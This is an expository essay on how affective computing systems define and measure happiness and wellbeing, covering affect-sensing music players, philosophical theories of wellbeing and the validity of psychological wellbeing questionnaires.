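# Defining and measuring happiness and wellbeing as goals of affective computing

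## What it means for a system to aim at happiness

Affective computing is the study and design of computer systems that recognise, interpret, imitate or influence human feeling. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the field in the 1990s and defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Its products include software that labels facial expressions, sensors that track a driver's stress, and voice assistants that adjust their tone to the speaker's. Many developers also hope to make their users happier. Gratch (2021) remarks in *The field of Affective Computing* that a technology's main purpose is often to let people feel particular emotions, "notably happiness".

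A *welfare goal* is a statement that a system should raise, protect or restore someone's happiness or wellbeing. Two welfare goals may use the same word for different things, such as a listener's mood over the next twenty minutes and the course of a whole life.

### The vocabulary of feeling

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life (or a part of it) goes for the person who lives it. Happiness is a psychological state of that person. Philosophers disagree about whether happiness is all there is to wellbeing, so the two words should not be used interchangeably.

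Affect covers emotions, moods, and bodily pleasure or discomfort. Two scales describe much of it. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, as do gloom and panic, which are both unpleasant. Some researchers prefer named categories to scales, and Gratch mentions one scheme with twenty-two categories.

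Emotions and moods differ mainly in how long they last and what causes them. *Music directs your mood* (van der Zwaag, 2012) describes an emotion as an intense reaction to a particular event that lasts seconds to minutes, and a mood as a milder state that lasts minutes to hours and often has no apparent cause. Gratch lists several components of emotion, including a judgement of the situation, changes in the body, facial and vocal expression, an urge to act, and the experience itself, and reports an emerging consensus that these are only loosely linked. Sensors measure bodily changes and expression, but claims about happiness usually concern the experience.

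Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Psychologists use the term subjective wellbeing for the combination of life satisfaction, frequent positive affect and infrequent negative affect. They also distinguish hedonic wellbeing, which is feeling good, from eudaimonic wellbeing, which is functioning well, with purpose, growth and good relationships. A medical student in exam term may have little hedonic wellbeing but plenty of eudaimonic wellbeing.

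### The affective loop

Systems that act on feeling usually run in a cycle. Sensors pick up signals such as a voice, a face or a pulse. Software uses these signals to estimate how the person feels, compares the estimate with a target, and chooses an action that should close the gap, such as playing a different song, giving a softer reply or suggesting a break. The sensors then take new readings and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this an affective loop. A thermostat works in much the same way, but temperature can be measured more directly than mood.

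Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011), in *Tune in to your emotions*, ran into this difficulty when they built a music player to improve the listener's mood. Because earlier attempts to recognise affect from physiology by machine learning had given disappointing results, they set a target for a bodily signal instead of estimating the listener's feelings. They chose skin temperature after a laboratory study with 24 people. Half heard eight minutes of songs they had picked themselves as reliably cheering, and the other half heard a sad cello piece. Finger temperature was lower in the cheerful group by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, so the player would try to lift mood by cooling the skin.

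Three men next wore a temperature sensor on the little finger while they worked at their own desks, and heard 27 songs from their own collections nine times each. For every song $k$ the software estimated a probability density $p_k(x)$ over the change $x$ in skin temperature that went with the song. It measured the change in standard deviations and corrected it for the starting temperature, since warm skin tends to cool whatever is playing. To cheer the listener, the player chose the songs with the highest values of

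$$P_k=\int_{-\infty}^{-0.5}p_k(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the song cools the skin by at least half a standard deviation. In a two-week trial with the same three men, blocks of five songs chosen in this way did lower skin temperature, and the fall was clear by the fourth song. Blocks chosen to raise it had no reliable effect.

### Construct, indicator, objective function, outcome

If this player were advertised as "improving wellbeing", the slogan would conflate four things, each of which can be right while the next is wrong. The *construct* is what the makers want to capture, here the valence of a mood. The *indicator* is the observable stand-in for the construct, here finger temperature. The *objective function* is the formula the system maximizes, here $P_k$. The *outcome* is whatever people look at afterwards to decide whether the system worked.

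An indicator of happiness may also reflect other things. Janssen and colleagues point out that movement, mental effort and coffee all alter the body's signals, and they did not separate pleasantness from tension or energy. Favourite songs and a mournful cello differ in more than pleasantness, so a cool finger may partly indicate excitement. Facial expressions have the same problem. Gratch gives the example of Rekognition, image-analysis software that Amazon advertised as able to "detect emotions such as happy or sad". Deep in the documentation, Amazon described these more carefully as emotions "that appear to be expressed on the face". The developers had trained the software to predict what an onlooker would read into a picture, and people also smile out of politeness, surprise or frustration.

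Even if finger temperature tracked mood perfectly, the formula could still be a bad one, because it scores each song separately. A player that followed it strictly would keep returning to the same few tracks. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that listeners habituate and that a working player needs some rule about variety. The designers of an earlier system, the Affective DJ of 1998, could not show that it worked, and they suspected that the heavy repetition of a few songs was the reason.

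Even if the formula is also corrected, the outcome can still mislead. Janssen and colleagues checked their player against ratings the listeners had given before the first session, when they predicted how each song would make them feel on a scale from −2 to +2. The songs chosen to cool the skin averaged 0.8 and the songs chosen to warm it averaged −0.4. This seems to support the player's choices, but ratings made in advance could not show how the songs affected a listener on a bad day. One participant came to a session frustrated, sad and tense, and his skin was warmer during the songs that should have cooled it than during the songs that should have warmed it. The researchers suggest that happy music may have annoyed him, but his favourable ratings of those songs, made weeks earlier, stayed the same. The trial also did not test whether the three men's lives went better, which is what a buyer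 might reasonably take "wellbeing" to mean.

### Five kinds of goal

The goals that designers actually state fall into roughly five kinds, and they leave different parts of this chain unspecified.

The most modest aim is to stop machines from upsetting people. Cowie's *Ethical issues in affective computing* includes this in the field's most obvious function, which it ties to the utilitarian aim of maximising net happiness. A familiar example of the problem is a voice assistant that talks over its user. Hume AI, a voice-software company, offered an interface that uses the speaker's tone to detect when they have finished, and so avoids "awkward overlaps". The offer appeared on *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an undated product page that was online in September 2025. This goal is comparatively easy to test because the machine itself causes the annoyance, and a developer can compare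 the clumsy version with the improved one.

Affective music players instead aim to bring people to a mood they choose. The University of Groningen's *Affective music player is perfect DJ* (2012), a news item about van der Zwaag's doctoral research, describes a device that steers users towards any mood they wish to be in, including anger. *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music* (van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink, 2013) tested such a player on ten people in an office, using skin conductance, which rises with sweating, to direct them towards an energised or a calm state. The researchers report that both mood and skin conductance moved as intended, but their claim that the effect lasted at least thirty minutes applies only to skin conductance. Because the user chooses the target, the designers need not decide which moods are good. However, if the user chooses badly, the player can meet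 its goal perfectly and do them no good. The method does not favour cheerfulness, and in every trial session Janssen and colleagues also had their player try to worsen the listener's mood.

Hume AI made a bolder promise on the same product page, saying that its voice interface "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The goal here is to maximise, with no chosen target mood and no level that counts as enough. The indicator is the user's reaction. The page does not define happiness or satisfaction, or explain how the two combine when they conflict. Hume AI also advertised "hundreds of dimensions of emotion", but a system that optimises has to reduce its measurements to something it can rank, and that step would require a theory of happiness.

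The company has since changed course. In January 2026 it appointed a new chief executive and licensed some of its technology to Google on a non-exclusive basis, and its co-founder Alan Cowen moved there (Hume AI, 2026). It still described its focus as "aligning artificial intelligence with human well-being", but its business was shifting to research services for AI laboratories. On its *About* page, Hume AI now calls itself "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI" and offers datasets, benchmarks and feedback systems to other developers. Hume AI tells developers that one of its current tools answers questions about a recording, such as how frustrated a caller sounds. The company now largely supplies indicators and leaves its customers to decide what to optimise with them.

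A fourth approach is to improve the conditions under which people tend to do well, rather than target their feelings directly. Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters of the University of Sydney argued for this approach in 2013, calling it *positive computing*. They drew on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation according to which people need autonomy, competence and good relations with others. Designers can treat a harm to wellbeing as a fault to repair, as when part of a social network's interface turns out to encourage bullying. They can also add a feature that supports wellbeing, such as a button for saying thanks, or build a whole product around it, such as SuperBetter, an app for developing resilience. These methods don't require sensors or estimates of anyone's mood, but they do require evidence that the condition in question contributes to the wellbeing of the people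 who use the product.

The most ambitious goal is lasting wellbeing. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize current systems for sorting emotional cues into categories and returning preset responses. One tutoring program they describe responded to a learner's fear with a fearful face and voice, then with joyful ones, whatever the learner was afraid of. They want systems to serve the long-term wellbeing of individuals and groups. They argue that momentary pleasure is not an adequate substitute for this goal, because a gambler may enjoy years of excitement while losing money, relationships and a career. They plan to collect long-term records of each person's beliefs, goals, actions and results, infer cause and effect in that person's emotional life from these records, and train software agents in simulation before they interact with people.

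This goal is still only a proposal, which Yin and colleagues offer as a conceptual foundation. Of the five goals, it comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a life going well. It is also the hardest to turn into an objective function, because the outcome takes years to appear while the sensors produce readings every second.

### What such goals leave open

Whichever goal a designer adopts, someone has to decide what makes a life go better: pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or goods that count whatever the person thinks of them. Measurement raises further questions about what psychologists' questionnaires capture, how far their scores can be trusted, and whether a score of seven from one person equals a seven from another. It is also necessary to work out how good and bad moments add up to a good year, and how much a face, a voice, a text message or a phone can reveal about what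 a person feels.

Even an exact estimate of how someone feels would leave several questions open. Maximizing positive feeling may be the wrong aim, since fear and grief have their uses. An estimate that was accurate while a system only observed may also become inaccurate once the system acts to raise it. Trials can examine whether people who feel better after ten minutes with a machine are better off six months later. The Groningen researchers hoped that their music player would make driving less aggressive, which would also benefit everyone else on the road. This raises the question of whose wellbeing counts and who may decide. The last, practical question is what a designer would have to write down before anyone else could check whether the system had done what its makers claimed.

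## Which theory of wellbeing the goal assumes

A welfare goal rests on some theory of what makes a life go well, even if its designers never chose one. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on building ethical principles into AI systems. It finds that anyone who applies such a principle first needs a definition of welfare, because otherwise the principle's aim is unclear.

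Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person regardless of how that person feels about them. Aristotle's account of flourishing belongs in this last group. L. W. Sumner's theory of authentic happiness does not fit neatly into any one group.

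These theories disagree about ordinary cases. Suppose a man's wife died six weeks ago, and in the evenings he talks to a voice assistant that detects his low mood from his speech. It can make him laugh within minutes by telling jokes and playing old songs. Whether this is good for him depends partly on facts about him and partly on which theory is true.

### Happiness and wellbeing are different questions

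Whether the widower is happy is a psychological question, but deciding whether his life is going well also requires a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives the example of Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. Someone who found this out could still believe that Ned had been happy, but would stop thinking that he was doing well.

Philosophers also disagree about the psychological question. Some hedonists identify happiness with a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, objects that this counts too much, since many pleasures, such as that of eating a cracker, do not seem to make anyone happier. On his view, happiness is a person's emotional condition as a whole, and its opposite is something like depression or anxiety. It includes joy rather than sadness, absorption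 and vitality rather than listlessness, and a background of calm and confidence. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) argues that happiness also consists largely of dispositions, such as a readiness to fall into a relaxed or cheerful mood. Several other philosophers reject this claim about dispositions.

A hedonist may have to call a deeply distressed woman happy if she keeps so busy that her days are mostly pleasant, apart from tearful breakdowns in occasional quiet moments. Haybron would not call her happy. Similarly, if the assistant fills all the widower's evenings, his average valence may be fairly high while his emotional condition is as bad as before.

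The two accounts probably give similar answers for most people. Still, one reason to prefer Haybron's is that a person's emotional condition affects body and behaviour more deeply than a passing pleasure does, and is a major source of later pleasure.

If Haybron is right, a machine designed to make people happy has to detect and change a disposition. It would need data on how the widower's mood changes over weeks, including how easily a small setback upsets him and what mood he returns to afterwards. Affect sensing could in principle supply some of this, but an assistant that measures his mood only during their conversations samples the moments when he is distracted.

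### Hedonism

Hedonism about wellbeing holds that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration. The best argument for the theory is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it in any way.

Bentham tended to treat pleasure as a sensation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to have a sensation in common. The philosopher Fred Feldman avoids this problem by treating pleasure as an attitude. People take pleasure *in* something, much as they hope for something, and they can do so without any particular bodily feeling. The widower might have no such feeling and still be pleased that his daughter phoned.

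Another objection concerns low-grade pleasures. In one thought experiment, a person chooses between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels very faint pleasure and can live for any length of time. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to accommodate this preference by counting a pleasure's quality as well as its intensity and duration, so that some pleasures are more valuable by their nature. Critics reply that if the nobility of a pleasure adds to its value, something besides pleasantness matters and Mill has given up hedonism.

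Hedonism is the theory of wellbeing that affective computing is best placed to serve. A machine would have to estimate how pleasant each moment is and then make it more pleasant. Its sensors provide only indirect evidence, but it is at least trying to estimate a feeling. Feldman's version is more demanding because it treats pleasure as an attitude towards something. A machine may be able to infer from the widower's bright tone of voice that he is pleased, but not what he is pleased about.

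A hedonist would agree that the laughter is good for the user, but only as a few minutes of pleasure. Any later harm also counts, such as missing out on company because his evenings are full. So even a hedonist can't judge the assistant by the user's mood at the end of a conversation.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick. In the 1989 version of his thought experiment, a machine can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. They would connect for life and would not remember having done so. If experiences are all that matter, people with average lives should connect, but most say they would not. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students (about 84%) given Nozick's scenario preferred reality.

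The fact that many people care about reality does not prove that it matters. Most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is valuable for its own sake. The argument depends on whether something else explains their answers better.

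Felipe De Brigard suggested that people may be reluctant to give up the life they know. He reversed the scenario by telling students that they were already living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to unplug. When told that real life would be worse, only 3 out of 24 chose reality. This result is weak evidence by itself, since people might value reality a good deal and still not want a much worse life. Stronger evidence comes from a version which stressed that life outside was quite unlike the one they knew, but neither better nor worse. In that version, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith got a similar result of 71% from a more varied group in two countries. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds aversion to risk as a possible influence, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

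Smith also criticised De Brigard's experiment because the groups were small and unplugging would have ended the students' existing relationships. Some students may therefore have been attached to particular people rather than to the status quo. Weijers accepts that this inflated the effect but thinks that some status quo bias remains. In 2011 he asked students whether a stranger should connect to the machine. About 48% said yes, and just over 60% did when the wording was designed to cancel any attachment to the status quo. He told the students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, which may have made it more attractive, and he later removed this wording. He concludes that responses to a relatively unbiased scenario are not strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

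People also may not accept the terms of the story. In Weijers's research, about a third of those who rejected the machine resisted some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Among people who preferred reality in another study, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople either resisted the story's terms or added to them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

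Hedonists can also reply that people who value activities for their own sake usually get more pleasure from them, so we would expect people to dislike the machine if hedonism were true. Feldman describes a form of hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true is worth more than pleasure taken in an illusion. Shelly Kagan suggests that hedonism might be right about how well a *person* is doing but wrong about how well that person's *life* is going. Someone in the machine could then be doing well even though her life was not going well.

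Whether or not these replies succeed, the experience machine shows a limit of affect sensing. Nozick stipulates that the simulated life feels just like the real one, so even perfect sensors of feeling would give the same readings in both. Suppose the widower's assistant learns to speak in his wife's voice, and on some evenings he forgets that she is dead. If contact with reality is part of wellbeing, he has lost something that could not be detected by measuring his mood.

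### Desire theories

Desire theories are partly a response to this problem. If a novelist wants to write a great novel, merely having the experience of writing one would not satisfy that desire. On the standard view, a desire is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they feel anything. Economists had a more practical reason to adopt such theories. They could not easily measure pleasure, but they could infer people's preferences from their choices.

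The theory's best feature is that it respects people's own priorities. It also fits the Groningen music player, whose users choose their own target mood. But in the simplest version, satisfying any current desire makes a person better off. This absurdly implies that a furious teenager who, for a moment, wants to shoot himself to punish his mother would be better off if he did. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not help much, as Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes each morning with a strong desire for more, which is free and unlimited. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without making that life any better. An assistant could do something similar to the widower if it made him crave its company every evening and then supplied it.

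Desire theorists can answer by prioritizing desires about one's life as a whole, since most people do not want to be addicts. But some people know too little to form such desires. A young man who grew up in a monastery may choose to stay only because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Theorists can then consider what people would want if they were fully informed. Yet a brilliant mathematician might know all about her options and still want above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

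A different problem is that many desires are for things that never affect the life of the person who has them. Griffin (1998), in *Happiness*, mentions the desire that our successors in the twenty-fifth century should flourish. If they do, it is odd to say that someone who died in the twenty-first has benefited. The most basic objection goes back to Aristotle, who thought we desire things because we think they are good. If so, satisfying the desire is not what makes them good for us.

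To serve desires, a machine would have to find out what a person wants and change the world accordingly. Affect sensing can help a little, because frustration in a voice may be a sign that something has gone wrong. But it usually can't show which desire is involved, let alone whether a distant desire has come true. The widower most wants his wife back, which nobody can give him. He may also want to spend the evening with her letters and be sad, in which case a joke would get in his way even if it made him laugh. The obvious way for a machine to learn what he wants is to ask him.

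### Adaptive preferences

Asking people what they want is an unreliable way to measure their wellbeing when their circumstances have led them to want very little. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who live under oppression often lower their expectations and find contentment in "small mercies". Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument based on the lives of women in India, some of whom had come to see domestic violence as a woman's lot. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. An extreme example is a slave who adopts his master's values and is content.

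A simple desire theory implies that a contented slave is doing well, since he gets the little he wants. Hedonism implies the same if he is cheerful enough. A hedonist can reply that real oppression usually brings a lot of pain, but then what is wrong with the slave's position depends on how he feels. A desire theorist can appeal to what the slave would want if he knew of better options. This is a stronger reply, but it means that his actual wants, which are all an observer can learn by asking, may be a poor guide to his welfare. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should look instead at what people are actually able to do and be.

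Not every adaptation is a sign of oppression, however. For his life to go well again, the widower will probably have to stop wanting things that only his wife could give him. This makes adaptation a difficult test for a machine to apply. Suppose that after a year he says he wants only the assistant's company in the evenings, and is content with that. He may have come to terms with his loss, or the assistant may have worn down his hope of anything better. His mood could be the same in either case, so telling them apart would require knowing what other company was available to him and how his wants had changed.

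### Authentic happiness

Sumner's theory deals with both tests while keeping happiness at the centre. He starts from a person's satisfaction with their life. Unlike a count of pleasures, this judgement covers the shape of a life as well as its moments, and it leaves the person free to decide what matters. A suffering artist who cares little for comfort may be wholeheartedly satisfied with her life.

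Sumner then requires a person's happiness to be informed, meaning that it responds to the life they really have, and autonomous, meaning that the values behind it are their own. The person in the experience machine fails the first condition and the contented slave fails the second. Sumner calls happiness that meets both conditions *authentic* and identifies wellbeing with it.

The most serious difficulty is that the verdict may be somewhat arbitrary. To judge their life satisfactory, a person has to decide how good is good enough, and their values may not settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness, someone could reasonably be satisfied with a two out of ten or only with a nine. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before his diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude and fortitude, yet still believe he is worse off.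 Requiring the verdict to be informed and autonomous does not remove the problem, since his may be both. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from desire theories that concern one's life as a whole. If this is right, the objections to those desire theories also apply to life satisfaction theories.

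A machine that aimed at authentic happiness would need the person's own verdict on their life, which only the person can give and which the questionnaires in the next section try to capture. It would also need information about whether the person's beliefs about their life were true and how they came by their values. Affect sensing can detect only the feelings that accompany the verdict. The machine's own methods also affect whether the happiness is authentic. The widower's pleasure in the assistant's jokes can be authentic if he knows that it is software. But if he is content because he thinks it loves him, his contentment rests on a false belief, and on Sumner's view it does little for his wellbeing.

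### Objective lists and flourishing

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whatever that person's attitude to them. Griffin's examples are happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations. Such a list easily explains what is missing from life in the experience machine and from the life of the contented slave. It also fits Calvo and Peters's positive computing, except that they treat autonomy, competence and good relations as conditions for wellbeing, whereas a list theorist would treat them as parts of it.

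Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. One answer is a hybrid theory on which friendship, for example, benefits a person only if they enjoy or want it. Another is to accept the charge but deny that it justifies interference, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing notes, one could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. Keeping the theory separate from interference is harder in a product, where the designer's list of goods directly affects what the machine does to its users.

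Aristotle's account explains what the items on a list have in common. He thought that the good of any being lies in doing well what is characteristic of it. Human beings characteristically use reason, so their good lies in using reason well, which means living virtuously. One objection is that a virtuous person may be a fine example of a human being without this being good for *them*. Modern followers often speak more broadly of fulfilling human capacities. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, gives the idea a more emotional form. He bases wellbeing on fulfilling one's nature and holds that authentic happiness is part of this.

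On any of these views the widower's laughter may have some value, but it is a small part of what matters. An assistant that persuaded him to accept his daughter's invitation to dinner might do more for him than one that amused him, even if the dinner was hard going. On an Aristotelian view it also matters whether he grieves well. Aristotle's good-tempered man is angry at the right things and for the right length of time, and one could say the same of grief. (Whether painful feelings are good for people is the subject of a later section.)

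Very little of this shows up in a face or a voice. Affect sensing could help measure happiness as one item on an objective list, but a friendship also depends on what the other person thinks and does. A count of the widower's phone calls would not show whether anyone is fond of him. Measuring flourishing would require evidence about his habits and choices over years, and a machine could influence these mainly by changing his opportunities.

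### Is it enough to make people feel better?

Cowie thinks critics of affective computing too easily overlook the good it can do. He thinks it is possible to engage with those who worry that unintended damage might outweigh the gain in happiness. Others deny that a shift towards positive feeling has any moral value, including Kantians, who start from autonomy and rationality, and those who say that the happiness worth pursuing is eudaimonic. Cowie says these critics "rule the natural positive out of court", so whatever is left is very likely to look bad. He admits that logic cannot compel them to change their minds, but he wants them to state their starting point openly, because many people do not share it.

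This is a fair demand, and it works best for modest goals. When a clumsy voice system irritates its users for no purpose, removing the irritation is good on almost any theory. Hedonists will value the reduction in displeasure, and desire theorists can say that users did not want to be irritated. But Cowie's description does not fit most eudaimonists. Aristotle believed that the flourishing life was also the most pleasant. *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* (Steinert and Dennis, 2022) argues that pleasure is not enough and that social media should serve eudaimonic wellbeing, which it says can include the hedonic kind.

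Tollon (2024), in *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics*, makes the same complaint from virtue ethics, which puts character at the centre of morality. He finds the hedonic view of technology too narrow, because people may truthfully report that social media makes them feel better while it is making them less self-reliant or more arrogant. He quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who warns that tallies of psychological gains and losses can leave out changes in people's character.

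Not all of Tollon's examples count against hedonism. Training for a marathon is unpleasant and hard drugs are pleasant, but a hedonist can point to the runner's later satisfaction and the addict's later misery. His stronger example compares two activities that give equal pleasure, drinking a morning coffee and giving advice to a friend. If the advice matters more, its extra value must come from something besides pleasure. A hedonist would have to deny that this extra value makes the adviser's own life go better, and some people will find that denial easy to accept.

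Virtue ethicists also face a difficulty, because a large body of psychological research suggests that situations predict people's behaviour better than character does. If people lack stable traits, virtue has little to consist of. Tollon takes this evidence seriously, but replies that people also create the situations that influence them, so designers can build technology that supports good habits. He thinks that single measurements cannot show whether designers have succeeded, and that one would have to follow people's habits over time. He cites a British study of children who use social media that looked at their empathy and honesty instead of asking how satisfied they were.

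Cowie's argument, applied to the widower, supports an assistant that gives him a pleasant hour and claims to do no more. Tollon would also want to know how a year of such evenings had affected him, for instance whether he still phoned his friends when he was low.

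## What psychologists' wellbeing questionnaires measure

To learn how a year of evenings with the assistant had affected the widower, someone would have to ask him, and psychologists have written many questionnaires for this. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, cite a review that counted 99 of them, covering 196 supposedly different aspects of wellbeing. They add that researchers adopted the word "wellbeing" partly because it sounded more scientific than "happiness".

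### The main questionnaires

The psychologist Ed Diener set out the model of subjective wellbeing in 1984, and researchers usually measure its parts separately. They often measure life satisfaction with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Its five statements concern life as a whole rather than areas such as work or health, so respondents decide for themselves what counts. Their answers come close to the verdict that Sumner put at the centre of wellbeing, but the scale does not test whether that verdict is informed and autonomous, as he required.

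Psychologists usually measure affect with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). Respondents rate how strongly they have felt each of 20 emotions over a period the researcher chooses. The positive half consists largely of energetic states such as enthusiasm and alertness, and the list does not include "happy", "calm" or "sad". A music player that calmed a tense office worker would probably lower his negative score, since he would feel less nervous, but it might not raise his positive score.

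Carol Ryff thought that Diener's model left out much of what theorists had written about living well. In 1989 she proposed six dimensions of what she called psychological wellbeing: self-acceptance, good relations with others, personal growth, purpose in life, autonomy, and environmental mastery, which means coping with the demands of everyday life. Self-determination theory lists three needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) and is the basis for METUX, a model for designing technology around them. "Autonomy" means different things on the two lists. Disabato and colleagues point out that for Ryff it means not conforming, and a typical item is about making decisions without regard to what everyone else is doing. In self-determination theory it means being free to act in one's own way. Someone who gladly follows a family tradition could therefore score low on Ryff's autonomy scale and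 high on one based on self-determination theory.

Martin Seligman's 2011 PERMA model combines feeling and functioning. The letters stand for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The PERMA-Profiler questionnaire has three items on each.

The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, is a short screening questionnaire, and a low score is a reason to check someone for depression. Its five statements are all positive and cover cheerfulness, calm, energy, sleep and interest in daily life, so better sleep can raise a person's score.

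The table gives the usual form of each instrument.

| Construct | Instrument and length | Response scale | Scoring | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale, 5 items | 1 to 7, disagreement to agreement | Sum, 5 to 35 | My life is close to what I would want it to be |
| Positive and negative affect | PANAS, 20 items | 1 to 5, hardly at all to extremely | Two sums, each 10 to 50 | How enthusiastic have you felt? |
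| Psychological wellbeing | Ryff's scales, several versions from 18 items upwards | Usually 1 to 6, disagreement to agreement | A separate score for each dimension | I have aims that give my life direction |
| Basic needs | Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, 24 items | 1 to 5, untrue to true | Satisfaction and frustration scored separately for each need | I feel close to people who matter to me |
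| PERMA | PERMA-Profiler, 23 items, 15 of them on the five elements | 0 to 10 | Mean of three items for each element | How often do you lose yourself in what you are doing? |
| Recent mood and energy | WHO-5, 5 items on the past two weeks | 0 to 5, never to all the time | Sum multiplied by 4, giving 0 to 100 | I have woken up feeling rested |

All of these scores rest on the substantial assumption that the steps on a scale are equal in size. Researchers also alter the questionnaires. For example, in the comparison of PERMA and subjective wellbeing described below, participants answered every item on the same five-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

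### Testing construct validity

The name of a questionnaire is no evidence of what it measures. Researchers usually start with reliability, the degree to which scores are free of random error. One common index is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has $k$ items and the average correlation between them is $\bar r$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, surveyed 517 American adults and found an alpha of 0.92 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.7 among its five items. The PERMA-Profiler's three engagement items had an alpha of only 0.58, or an average correlation of about 0.3. A high alpha shows that the items correlate with one another, but it doesn't show that they are good questions, because five near-copies of a bad question would also correlate.

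The next test is convergence. A measure should correlate with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones obtained in a different way, such as a friend's rating. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) uses a model of this kind, with several indicators and several raters. Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are, and researchers can correct for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}.$$

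In Goodman and colleagues' data, life satisfaction correlated 0.75 with positive emotion, or 0.82 after correcting for measurement error. The correction raised the correlation between life satisfaction and engagement more, from 0.38 to 0.52, because the engagement scale was so noisy.

A measure should also discriminate, that is, correlate less with measures of other things. A questionnaire fails to do this when it includes the causes of what it is supposed to measure. Disabato and colleagues mention a critique of the Oxford Happiness Scale, many of whose items concern possible causes of happiness, such as kindness and a sense of humour. If an app encouraged kindness, its users could score higher on that scale without being happier.

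Prediction is harder to test because researchers have to follow people over time. For *Measuring Well-Being*, a doctoral thesis separate from Goodman and colleagues' paper, 601 people answered questionnaires twice, a month apart. Ryff's psychological wellbeing was the best predictor in one analysis, but another found no substantial differences between the types of wellbeing. A month is also rather short for testing a construct that includes purpose in life.

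A trial also needs an instrument that is sensitive to change, so that scores change when the person's condition does. How much they should change depends on the construct. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People reported clearly better feelings and much less stress for Saturdays and Sundays than for weekdays, but their ratings of their lives as a whole were almost the same at weekends. A good measure of life evaluation should be this stable, which makes it a poor way to find out whether an app improved how someone felt on a particular day.

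### One kind of wellbeing or two?

Psychologists disagree about whether their questionnaires measure one kind of wellbeing or two. The example of the medical student in exam term suggests that feeling good and functioning well are different, but in surveys, people who report one usually report the other.

Goodman and colleagues measured subjective wellbeing with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, one question about happiness and three about negative emotion, and compared it with the five elements of PERMA. They estimated a *latent correlation* of 0.98, which is the correlation between the two underlying factors after allowing for measurement error. The correlation was still 0.95 after they removed happiness and positive emotion, so it wasn't high only because both models include positive emotion. They also looked for people who were high on one kind of wellbeing and low on the other, but found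 only three groups, whose members were low, middling or high on everything.

The size of the correlation depends partly on the method. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which factor each subscale belongs to. If a subscale is related to both factors, the model can account for this only through a higher correlation between them, which may inflate the estimate. Exploratory methods let every subscale relate to every factor. When Goodman and colleagues used one, the correlation fell to about 0.85, and the two factors no longer matched the two models of wellbeing. One factor combined relationships with life satisfaction and the emotions, and the other combined engagement, meaning and accomplishment.

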